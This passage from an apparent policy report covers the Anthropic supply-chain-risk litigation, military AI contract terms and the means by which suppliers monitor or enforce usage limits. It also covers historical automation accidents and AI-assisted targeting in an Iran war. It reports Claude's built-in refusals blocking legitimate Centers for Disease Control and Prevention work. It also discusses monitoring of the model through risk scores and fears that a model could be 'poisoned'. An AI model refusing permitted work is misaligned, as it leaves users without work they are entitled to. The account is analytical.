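Lin also ruled against Trump's order to the agencies and Hegseth's ban on all business between military contractors and Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier and could not remove the section 4713 designation. So after September the department could still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, but a contractor could use Claude for unrelated customers.

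The judges also gave different weight to the same events. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas relied on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin discussed one such case from 2025, in which the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the outcome.

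Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which he said left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin traced the dispute to a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a software vendor. Michael took the comment as questioning that use, but he did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop it. Amodei confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection.

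A reader can accept both courts' accounts of the facts and still disagree about the law. Lin found no articulable reason to think that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its model. The D.C. Circuit found that the department could reasonably doubt whether the model would do what commanders asked. Such doubt matters in a military operation, but it is unclear whether Congress meant a law on supply chain risk to cover limits that a supplier states openly. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

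Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the vendor could justify the designation. Unpredictability alone would justify excluding every supplier of language models. The government had conceded before Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its lack of trust in the vendor was the only one of the two reasons left for singling out Anthropic.

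In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the section 4713 designation during the case. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of military AI supplies during a war. Michael insisted in early September that the label still applied despite Lin's ruling, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*.

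On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision on the petition seems to have been reported by early December, so the September ruling stands for now.

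The ruling may influence companies that it does not legally bind. Lawyers at Blank Rome, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply chain risk and that contractors face more uncertainty. A supplier that wants to build a limit into its model has to consider that the department may cite the limit as grounds for excluding the supplier.

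### What the released contract papers show

The Intercept obtained the contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, in 2026 through a freedom of information lawsuit and reported on them on 8 September. They show a much closer relationship than a software sale. All four companies agreed to exchange information with the department. The department could give them test data for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies would comment on those plans, brief officials on how their models perform, forecast the risks of future models and join simulated exercises.

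This exchange could help both parties write better use cases. A supplier that knows the mission can warn that its model handles a certain kind of image badly, and an officer who has seen the model fail will more readily distrust a wrong answer. The exchange also gives suppliers influence over what the customer buys. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. She called for independent assessment.

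An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff install and use the system. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. The government redacted all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section, which might let OpenAI monitor use, let the department monitor the model, or do something else. The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence of what those companies agreed, because the government had not yet produced their agreements for classified networks.

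A contract modification numbered P00003 contains a request for a version of OpenAI's model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it would seldom turn down a military user's request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a separate paper, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of P00003. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those released is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed contract.

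Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to investigate. OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the phrase was in the final contract. Evans said the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the department, and that OpenAI had rejected the wording and the department had agreed to remove it. Outsiders cannot check this without the complete signed contract. But even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for a model that would rarely refuse. This matters because a refusal is one of the few limits that can take effect during use.

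### What a supplier can see or stop on a classified network

Suppose a company supplies software that advises an air-defence unit on the identity of aircraft, under a contract that forbids autonomous weapons. The unit later connects the software's output to a launcher, so that a "hostile" label fires an interceptor at the aircraft without an officer's decision. The supplier has five main ways to enforce the ban, but only some would let it detect the new connection.

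| Means of enforcement | What the supplier can see | What the supplier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Nothing, unless someone reports a breach | Nothing at the time. It can complain, sue or decline to renew. |
| Limits built into the model | Nothing | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden |
| Supplier-run hosting | Usage records, if the contract and security rules allow it | Possibly the whole service |
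| Supplier staff on site | The work they take part in | Nothing, unless the contract gives them that power |
| Audit | Past records, or an auditor's findings | Further breaches, if a finding has consequences |

Contract wording is the weakest of the five on a classified network. Lin found that Anthropic's limits for defence work were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them technically, see the department's prompts or directly observe how the department used Claude. When Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether a particular strike in Iran had involved the company's tools, he said he did not know. A supplier in that position depends on press reports, whistle-blowers or the customer's honesty to learn of a breach. Contract wording still has some effect, because a department lawyer who reviews the new launcher connection may see the ban and object.

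A limit built into the model works without any connection to the supplier. If a user asks Claude to choose a target and fire, a trained refusal could stop the request. But in the air-defence example, the model receives the same radar track and gives the same label as before. Only what the model's output is connected to has changed, so the model has no new request to refuse. Surveillance can also be hard to detect, since a thousand separate requests for information about individuals may each look like ordinary intelligence work. Built-in limits can also block legitimate tasks, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

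The commercial version of Claude has another layer of protection that detects harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. The government version, Claude Gov, still records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitoring cannot interrupt the model.

A supplier that ran the servers itself would have much more power, because it might be able to read usage records and cut off access after a breach of contract. That power also alarmed the department. Michael warned in his memo of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that Anthropic could disable during an operation. Anthropic showed, without being contradicted, that once it hands over the model, it cannot access, change or shut it down. An update requires a whole new model, which the department and cloud companies test before use. The government then stopped relying on the shutdown claim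 and argued that a future version might arrive already "poisoned".

Almost any means of enforcing the supplier's limits would therefore also let it interrupt a military operation. The parties could reduce this conflict by giving the supplier access to summary records and a right to end the service only after, say, 60 days' notice. The customer would then have time to prepare a fallback, but the supplier could not step in immediately to stop a strike that the contract forbids.

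Staff on site are the most likely of the five to notice the launcher connection, because an engineer who helps install a system can see what it connects to. But the amendment describes OpenAI's engineers as helping the military use the technology, and nothing in the reported text gives them a right to stop that use. Secrecy rules may also prevent an engineer from telling the company what happened. Since the engineer's job is to make the system work for the unit, reporting the unit would also take some courage.

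Audit seems the most promising way to verify limits without giving the supplier an off switch. An inspector with the right clearance could examine the risk scores that Claude Gov already records, check which systems receive the model's output, and report to both parties only whether a breach occurred. The inspector would need to be independent of the command under review and would probably need a duty to inform Congress. An audit would not prevent the first breach, and it could find only what the system records. It would still have a fair chance of finding a connection to a launcher that stayed in place for months.

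A utility could use the same methods more easily, because secrecy laws rarely prevent it from showing its supplier what a tool does. A contract for the grid switching adviser could give the supplier a monthly extract of the logs, so both parties could see whether the tool had begun to prepare or send orders. The utility would still have good reason to refuse the supplier a live connection to control equipment, because an attacker could exploit that connection.

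Anthropic's two limits cover only autonomous weapons and surveillance, so even perfect enforcement would not protect human authority over decisions made with decision-support systems. A supplier would have to negotiate that protection separately for each use case.

### Should government or suppliers set the limits?

The argument for government control starts from the fact that voters can remove a president but not the management of a software company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that the president and the secretary must determine "how best to balance the competing risks". The argument is strong when the question is whether to carry out an operation, as Amodei conceded in February. It is weaker when a supplier says that its product cannot do a task safely, because a supplier can state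 its product's limits, as a crane manufacturer does with a load rating, without claiming authority over the customer's operations.

The crane comparison fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare better than its limit on surveillance. The company argued that Claude was unreliable in both settings, but it also said that giving up the limits would contradict its deeply held values. How far the state may watch its citizens is a political choice, and it is reasonable to object when a private company makes it. But Congress is elected too, so the argument from elections supports limits in statute at least as well as it supports leaving the matter to the defense secretary. Voters also cannot judge terms that the government has blacked out.

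Dependable supply is a separate concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that an AI vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that constrained models might shut down and cause important operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

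Michael said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to a limit. If this account is accurate, the procedure was unworkable for urgent cases, since an air-defence officer with 55 seconds cannot telephone a supplier. The account would also give some support to Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company sought any role beyond its usage policy, and by Michael's own account the call was a way to relax a ban. Even so, a supplier should either agree exceptions in advance or offer none.

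The government can also make supply unreliable. After Trump's order, several agencies cut off Claude within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise the model on 28 February, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used it. A customer that fears losing a tool, for whatever reason, can keep a second supplier and practise a fallback. The department had several suppliers to choose from, and Anthropic had offered an orderly handover. A summary in the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that the department invoked a rarely used law rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement.

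Suppliers' best argument is that they know how their models fail. In an email of 15 January, Amodei said that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and did not second-guess military expertise. A developer sees how a model behaves across far more tasks than any one customer does. But the department tests each new version on realistic military prompts without Anthropic's supervision, and Anthropic cannot see how the model performs in service. Each party therefore lacks part of the evidence. The supplier's knowledge justifies a duty to disclose known faults and a say in test thresholds, but it does not by itself justify a permanent ban, because a later model may pass tests that the present one would fail.

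Suppliers can also point to gaps in the law. An agency might lawfully obtain many separate records about people, and AI could combine them into detailed accounts of millions of lives at once. US policy on weapons sets a standard of "appropriate" human judgement but does not define how much that is. Until Congress acts, a supplier's refusal may be the only firm limit on a particular use.

One company's refusal restricts only the use of its own product. The department reached agreements with competitors almost immediately, and if those agreements set weaker limits, Anthropic's refusal mainly changed which model the military uses. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, doubts that any of these limits mean much. She told The Intercept that companies announced firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" for the military.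 An autonomous system need not be a weapon, so the contracts do not prove that the companies broke their word, but the public cannot check where the companies drew the line between the two.

People with no stake in Anthropic's sales also supported it in court. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on its side in the D.C. Circuit, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in a personal capacity. The dispute therefore did not simply divide soldiers from technology companies, though this support does not settle who should set the limits.

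Congress is better placed to set general rules on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because a statute binds the department whichever model it buys and does not depend on a supplier's bargaining power. Contracts are better suited to details that legislators cannot foresee, such as the operating limits and test thresholds for a particular use. The customer has its own reasons to want those terms, so the supplier would have less need to police them.

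## What do past accidents show about divided authority?

Laws, licences and contracts can name who makes a decision, but that person usually depends on other people and on machines for the facts. Official inquiries into four accidents that predate modern AI describe how this went wrong. A warship's crew rejected correct data, missile crews accepted a wrong label, pilots received opposite orders from a machine and a controller, and grid operators assumed all was well because their alarm system was silent.

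### How the Vincennes crew rejected correct data

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Two missiles hit the airliner seven minutes later.

Accounts differ on what the ship's system displayed. The Stanley Center writes that Aegis, the ship's radar and fire-control system, wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), found that Aegis had recorded only a civil transponder code from the aircraft and a steady climb to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit. The crew, however, had reported an Iranian F-14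 fighter descending towards them.

The fighter label came from a person who misread a separate piece of equipment. The identification supervisor had a display that picked up transponder replies from a fixed distance, even as the aircraft moved. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept the setting for almost 90 seconds, so the display was still picking up signals from the airport after the airliner had flown on. A military aircraft on the ground there may have sent the code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The supervisor announced an F-14, and a colleague added that label to the large screens in front of the captain. Aegis had not identified the aircraft as an F-14, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types.

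The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so crew members had to read it from small displays at their own consoles. In the last minute, one of them repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The investigators never fully explained this. He may have confused altitude with range, or others may have mistaken his range reports for altitudes. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone who already expects an attack unconsciously makes the evidence fit. The captain's air-defence adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report on. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge him.

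The crew also took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility. Its pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency, and the investigators criticised the warnings for not making clear which aircraft they were meant for.

Captain Will Rogers had the authority to fire, but he also asked the regional task force commander for approval. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. He had no live data link to check the identification, so his approval added no new information. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of the possible threat, and he spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

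Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found no negligence or culpable conduct by the crew. He pointed to stress, lack of time and Iran's decision to let an airliner fly near a battle. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal and censured the adviser. Crowe doubted that one fact would have settled the matter, and the defense secretary had the censure withdrawn. Crowe was right that an attacker can also climb, but Fogarty considered altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how the Navy acquired and developed its systems.

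Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the transponder display follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to train among simulated airliners. The defense secretary approved the recommendations, with some changes, and sent them to the Navy for action.

### How Patriot crews accepted a wrong label

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot's computers classify the objects its radar detects, and the control station displays the results as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

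The Tornado received the second label while returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The battery's crew believed that a missile was attacking them, and they had authority to defend themselves. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report reported that US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and found that the battery's crew had fired "in accordance with existing procedures". If so, the procedures allowed a crew to destroy a friendly aircraft based on a wrong label. Britain's Ministry of Defence also cited a failure of the identification system, but described the American troops as inexperienced and "heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", according to The Register (2004).

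The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. The system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, when crews have little time to question how the software has classified each target. But in 30 days the batteries engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low error rate could lead them to shoot one down.

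The board asked for better identification, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and changes to software, displays and training that would give operators more control. Patriot intercepted at least eight of the nine missiles, and probably the ninth. A crew that stops to question every label could miss a real missile, so the changes carry a risk. The corridors seem the best of the proposals because planners can set them up in advance, so they take little of the crew's time.

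### Doctrine and training for Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology differently, and that their choices about doctrine, training and certification can build in automation bias. Efforts to reduce the bias can succeed, but CSET warns that mishaps remain possible.

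The Army's training choices had affected its Patriot crews long before the war. According to a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of all aircraft had "atrophied". Telling them to supervise the software more closely would not by itself have restored those skills.

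On the Vincennes, by contrast, people were responsible for identifying aircraft. Rogers did not usually read his own console because he thought his operators were better trained to read theirs. He had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer coordinating the air-defence team. Crist concluded that this removed a double check on the team's reports. The officer beside Rogers later testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

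He therefore relied on colleagues much as the Patriot crews relied on software. Training the Vincennes crew to distrust computers could have made matters worse, since the computer was right. Training them to check any report that might justify firing, whether it came from a person or a machine, would have been more useful. The two cases cannot show which service's practice is safer, because they happened 15 years apart and accident inquiries reveal little about how often crews catch a wrong label. Researchers have to measure that in experiments.

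### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet under the control of a centre in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

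| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not take in the message. |
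| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide. |

The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out the TCAS order to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller "is guiding us down", and the crew kept descending. The controller did not know about either TCAS order. He saw that the Tupolev had begun to descend, thought he had resolved the conflict and turned to another flight.

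The pilots had authority over their aircraft, but the rules did not make clear whether they should follow the controller or TCAS when the two gave conflicting orders. The Tupolev's operating manual described visual lookout and obedience to air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. An international document included a note against manoeuvring contrary to a TCAS order, but that document mainly covered technical specifications.

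The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended contrary to the TCAS order. It also blamed the contradictory rules and the Swiss air navigation company, which had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years. The controller was working at two desks while a colleague rested. Technicians had switched off the main telephone system for maintenance, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through by phone.

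The crews could have avoided the collision if both had followed only the controller or both had followed only TCAS. The BFU found that the controller's instruction would still have prevented it if TCAS had not intervened. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* quotes the BFU's finding that the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had obeyed TCAS.

The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its rules in November 2003 so that a TCAS order takes precedence over a controller's instruction. Japan had requested this change after two Japanese airliners nearly collided in 2001. The BFU also recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty and that TCAS send its orders to controllers automatically. Sending the orders automatically would help because, even under the precedence rule, a controller who does not know about an order may keep contradicting it.

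### How a silent alarm misled grid operators in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room failed at about 14:14, according to BTW Media. The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before the first high-voltage line touched a tree and failed, just before 15:06. No alarms alerted the operators to the line failures that followed, and the blackout spread across the region soon after 16:00.

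FirstEnergy's operators had the main responsibility for keeping their part of the grid reliable. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official inquiry, found that they failed to respond because they lacked the information or insight to see that they needed to. The company had no procedure for keeping operators informed about whether their monitoring tools were working, no effective way to test those tools after repairs, and no backup way to monitor the grid. Its computer staff and operators also lacked effective procedures for communicating with each other.

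MISO, a regional coordinator, oversaw FirstEnergy and 36 other grid areas but had less authority over its members than the neighbouring coordinator had over its own. MISO's monitoring software also lacked live data from an important line outside FirstEnergy's area. Each organisation therefore had part of the responsibility and an incomplete view of the grid.

The task force also blamed FirstEnergy for poor planning and for failing to trim trees. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traced the causes to decisions by people and organisations, and rejected explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". This is fair, because FirstEnergy could have prepared for a software failure, for example by having the alarm system send a test signal every minute so that a missing signal would warn the operators. Zurich had a similar weakness on the night of the Überlingen collision. The maintenance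 work had disabled a visual conflict alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, and the controller's screen did not show that the alert was off. The BFU recommended that workstations show when the alert is unavailable.

The task force put mandatory reliability standards at the top of its 46 recommendations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The United States later adopted such standards.

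### Would human approval have prevented these accidents?

Requiring a person to approve each action would not have prevented the blackout, because no machine was proposing an action. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have stopped the blackout from spreading by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, but its operators needed a reason to do so, which an approval rule would not have given them.

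The Vincennes already complied with such a rule, since Rogers decided to fire and a more senior commander agreed. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made the decision to fire. In both cases, approval could have helped only if someone had checked the identification against other evidence. The Patriot crew could have used a safe corridor or data from another radar. But a second source can also mislead, as the transponder display did on the Vincennes. The ship's crew needed to know that the code on the display might have come from a different aircraft.

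At Überlingen, a rule requiring the controller's permission to follow TCAS would probably have prevented the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended below it. But the same rule would be dangerous for other flights. The controller noticed the conflict only 43 seconds before the collision, and if he had missed it altogether, both crews could have been waiting for his permission when they collided.

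Aviation regulators gave priority to TCAS instructions, which limits human discretion in the last seconds before a collision. The BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final say, but argued that they have no better basis than TCAS for choosing whether to climb or descend. It still recommended letting them refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft, for instance if they know that an engine failure makes a climb unsafe.

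## How are people deciding with AI in current wars?

In each of the accidents between 1988 and 2003, people acted on a few wrong or missing facts. In the war the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, US forces had to get such facts right for thousands of targets. They used the software company Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI decision-support system that combines intelligence, suggests targets and proposes ways to strike them. Israel used its own systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Both armed forces say that people make the final decision to strike. The dispute is about what those people check and how much time they have.

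### One target's path through Maven

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have software search drone video. Analysts then typically spent sixteen-hour days watching for small anomalies, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Maven now also processes radar signals, satellite images and electronic communications, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who worked on Maven in its early days, put the number of sources at 170 in *AI, Drones, and the Iran War*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel held about three months into the war.

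Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a tunnel while a drone is overhead. Accounts by current and former officials suggest roughly this division of work:

| Step | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Spots the truck, labels it a launcher and tracks it | Analysts check the label |
| Combining intelligence | Adds signals and images from other sources to a shared map | Analysts judge whether the sources refer to the same truck |
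| Nomination | Ranks the launcher against other possible targets | Staff decide whether to nominate it for a strike |
| Choice of weapon | Suggests a unit, a munition and a direction of attack | Planners accept or change the suggestion |
| Legal and civilian-harm checks | Helps to estimate the harm to civilians | Analysts review the estimate, and a military lawyer advises |
| Approval | Displays the target and the strike plan | A commander approves or rejects the strike |
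| Strike | Guides the munition, if it is a guided one | A crew or unit launches it |
| Assessment | Reviews damage reports and produces a new target list | Analysts judge whether the strike worked |

The table's right-hand column describes how the process should work, but the public accounts do not show that people made every check on every target. The legal step is particularly unclear. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether a strike would be legal. If a lawyer starts from the software's answer, the check is less independent than the table suggests.

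Shanahan said that a three-star commander usually decides whether to hit the nominated targets. Very sensitive ones may go to a four-star commander, the defense secretary or the White House. The commander relies on the staff to explain why a target is worth hitting, and these conversations can be very brief. By then, Maven may have supplied the target's label, its priority ranking, the choice of weapon and part of the harm estimate. If a truck labelled as a target is really a water tanker, all four can rest on the same mistake, so the commander can't treat their agreement as evidence that the label is correct.

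The launcher is a dynamic target, one discovered during operations. Shanahan said the process for such targets could take "single-digit minutes". Staff have longer to check a deliberate target, such as a known headquarters, because it is nominated and vetted ahead of time, but the information can go out of date before the strike.

Stanley demonstrated the software at a Palantir conference in March. According to KTVZ, it identified possible targets and moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, another speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, counted four clicks and compared the program to business software for managing customers. The demonstration shows that nothing in the interface slows commanders down, but it leaves out any discussion that takes place between clicks, so it is poor evidence that they approve strikes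 without thought.

### Faster targeting with fewer people

Stanley testified that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region from weeks to hours. He did not say when either measurement started and ended. The "seconds" may measure how long the software takes to match a target with a weapon, not how long a person reviews the result. Stanley was also asking Congress to support expanding the system from about 50,000 users to more than three million.

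Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, said in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts. Software that reads this information could plausibly find a threat that people would otherwise miss, or evidence that a supposed threat is harmless.

Tech Brew reports that AI apparently reduced the number of people needed for targeting in Iran to about 20. This is usually compared with a targeting cell of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison appears to come from a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of CSET, so it predates the Iran campaign. She studied the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had developed its use of Maven through exercises. The comparison covers how much targeting work the two staffs could handle, not how often they were right. Many of the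 2,000 presumably copied data between systems, and cutting that work is no loss, but some may also have noticed when a building had changed.

Evidence on accuracy is thinner and less favourable. In US military tests, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, according to Tech Brew. The software may have improved since, and analysts can compare its labels with other sources. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven's early use in Somalia reduced civilian harm. Harm increased when the US military introduced Maven there, though the timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

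Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations that he used to hope faster software would give analysts more time for each target, but he is no longer sure it will, because the pressure to "do more" has become so intense. In his experience, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of any campaign. He also questioned the value of hitting a thousand targets a day if ten well-chosen ones would achieve the aim.

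### How much time did each decision take in Iran?

The White House announced on 8 April that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of what the US government calls Operation Epic Fury. These included more than 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets, Klare reports. The Conversation's *US military leans into AI for attack on Iran* cites a Washington Post figure of 1,000 targets on the first day. In a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, Stanley refers to 2,000 targets in 96 hours.

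Dividing the time by the number of targets gives an average interval:

| Period | Targets | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 96 hours | 2,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| First 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds |

Feldstein made a similar calculation for the first day and got about seventy seconds per decision. His figure is a little low, and it holds only if one person reviewed every target in turn, starting when the war began. Fifty teams working in parallel for those 24 hours would each have had 72 minutes per target, and staff had also vetted deliberate targets before the war. But if a single commander had to approve all 1,000 targets that day, then even without sleep they could have spent at most 86 seconds on each.

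Nobody outside the military seems to have a measured review time for this campaign. Shanahan's "single-digit minutes" is an experienced officer's estimate of the whole process for a dynamic target. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official on the same panel, argued that faster targeting makes it harder to be certain who the target is and to limit harm to bystanders. That seems right for dynamic targets, but a long review of a deliberate target can fail just as badly if everyone consults the same outdated record.

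### Which language models did US forces use?

In late 2024 the military added Anthropic's Claude to Maven. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by importance. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used Claude in Iran for purposes including "target identification". The department had started its six-month phase-out of Anthropic's products only the day before the war began.

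Reports differ on Claude's role. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The distinction may be small in practice. If an officer nominates a building that Claude identified, the officer has formally created the target, but the software's output directed the officer's attention to it.

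The military also used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that Stanley, in the declaration, credited a government version of Grok with helping to deploy more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in the first four days. Stanley made the declaration to support dismissing a lawsuit against a Mississippi power plant that supplies the model's data centres, so the government had a reason to emphasise how much the military needed Grok. "Helping" could cover anything from drafting orders to choosing targets, and the declaration does not establish how the military divided the work between Grok and Claude.

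Shanahan would have preferred a period of experiments before anyone used commercial language models in combat. He doubts that the Pentagon completed independent evaluations first. He is more worried about models that rank targets or develop plans than about ones that help write orders.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, while a UN mission reported 157 deaths. The school, which had its own website, stood fewer than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall separating the two appeared between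 2013 and 2016.

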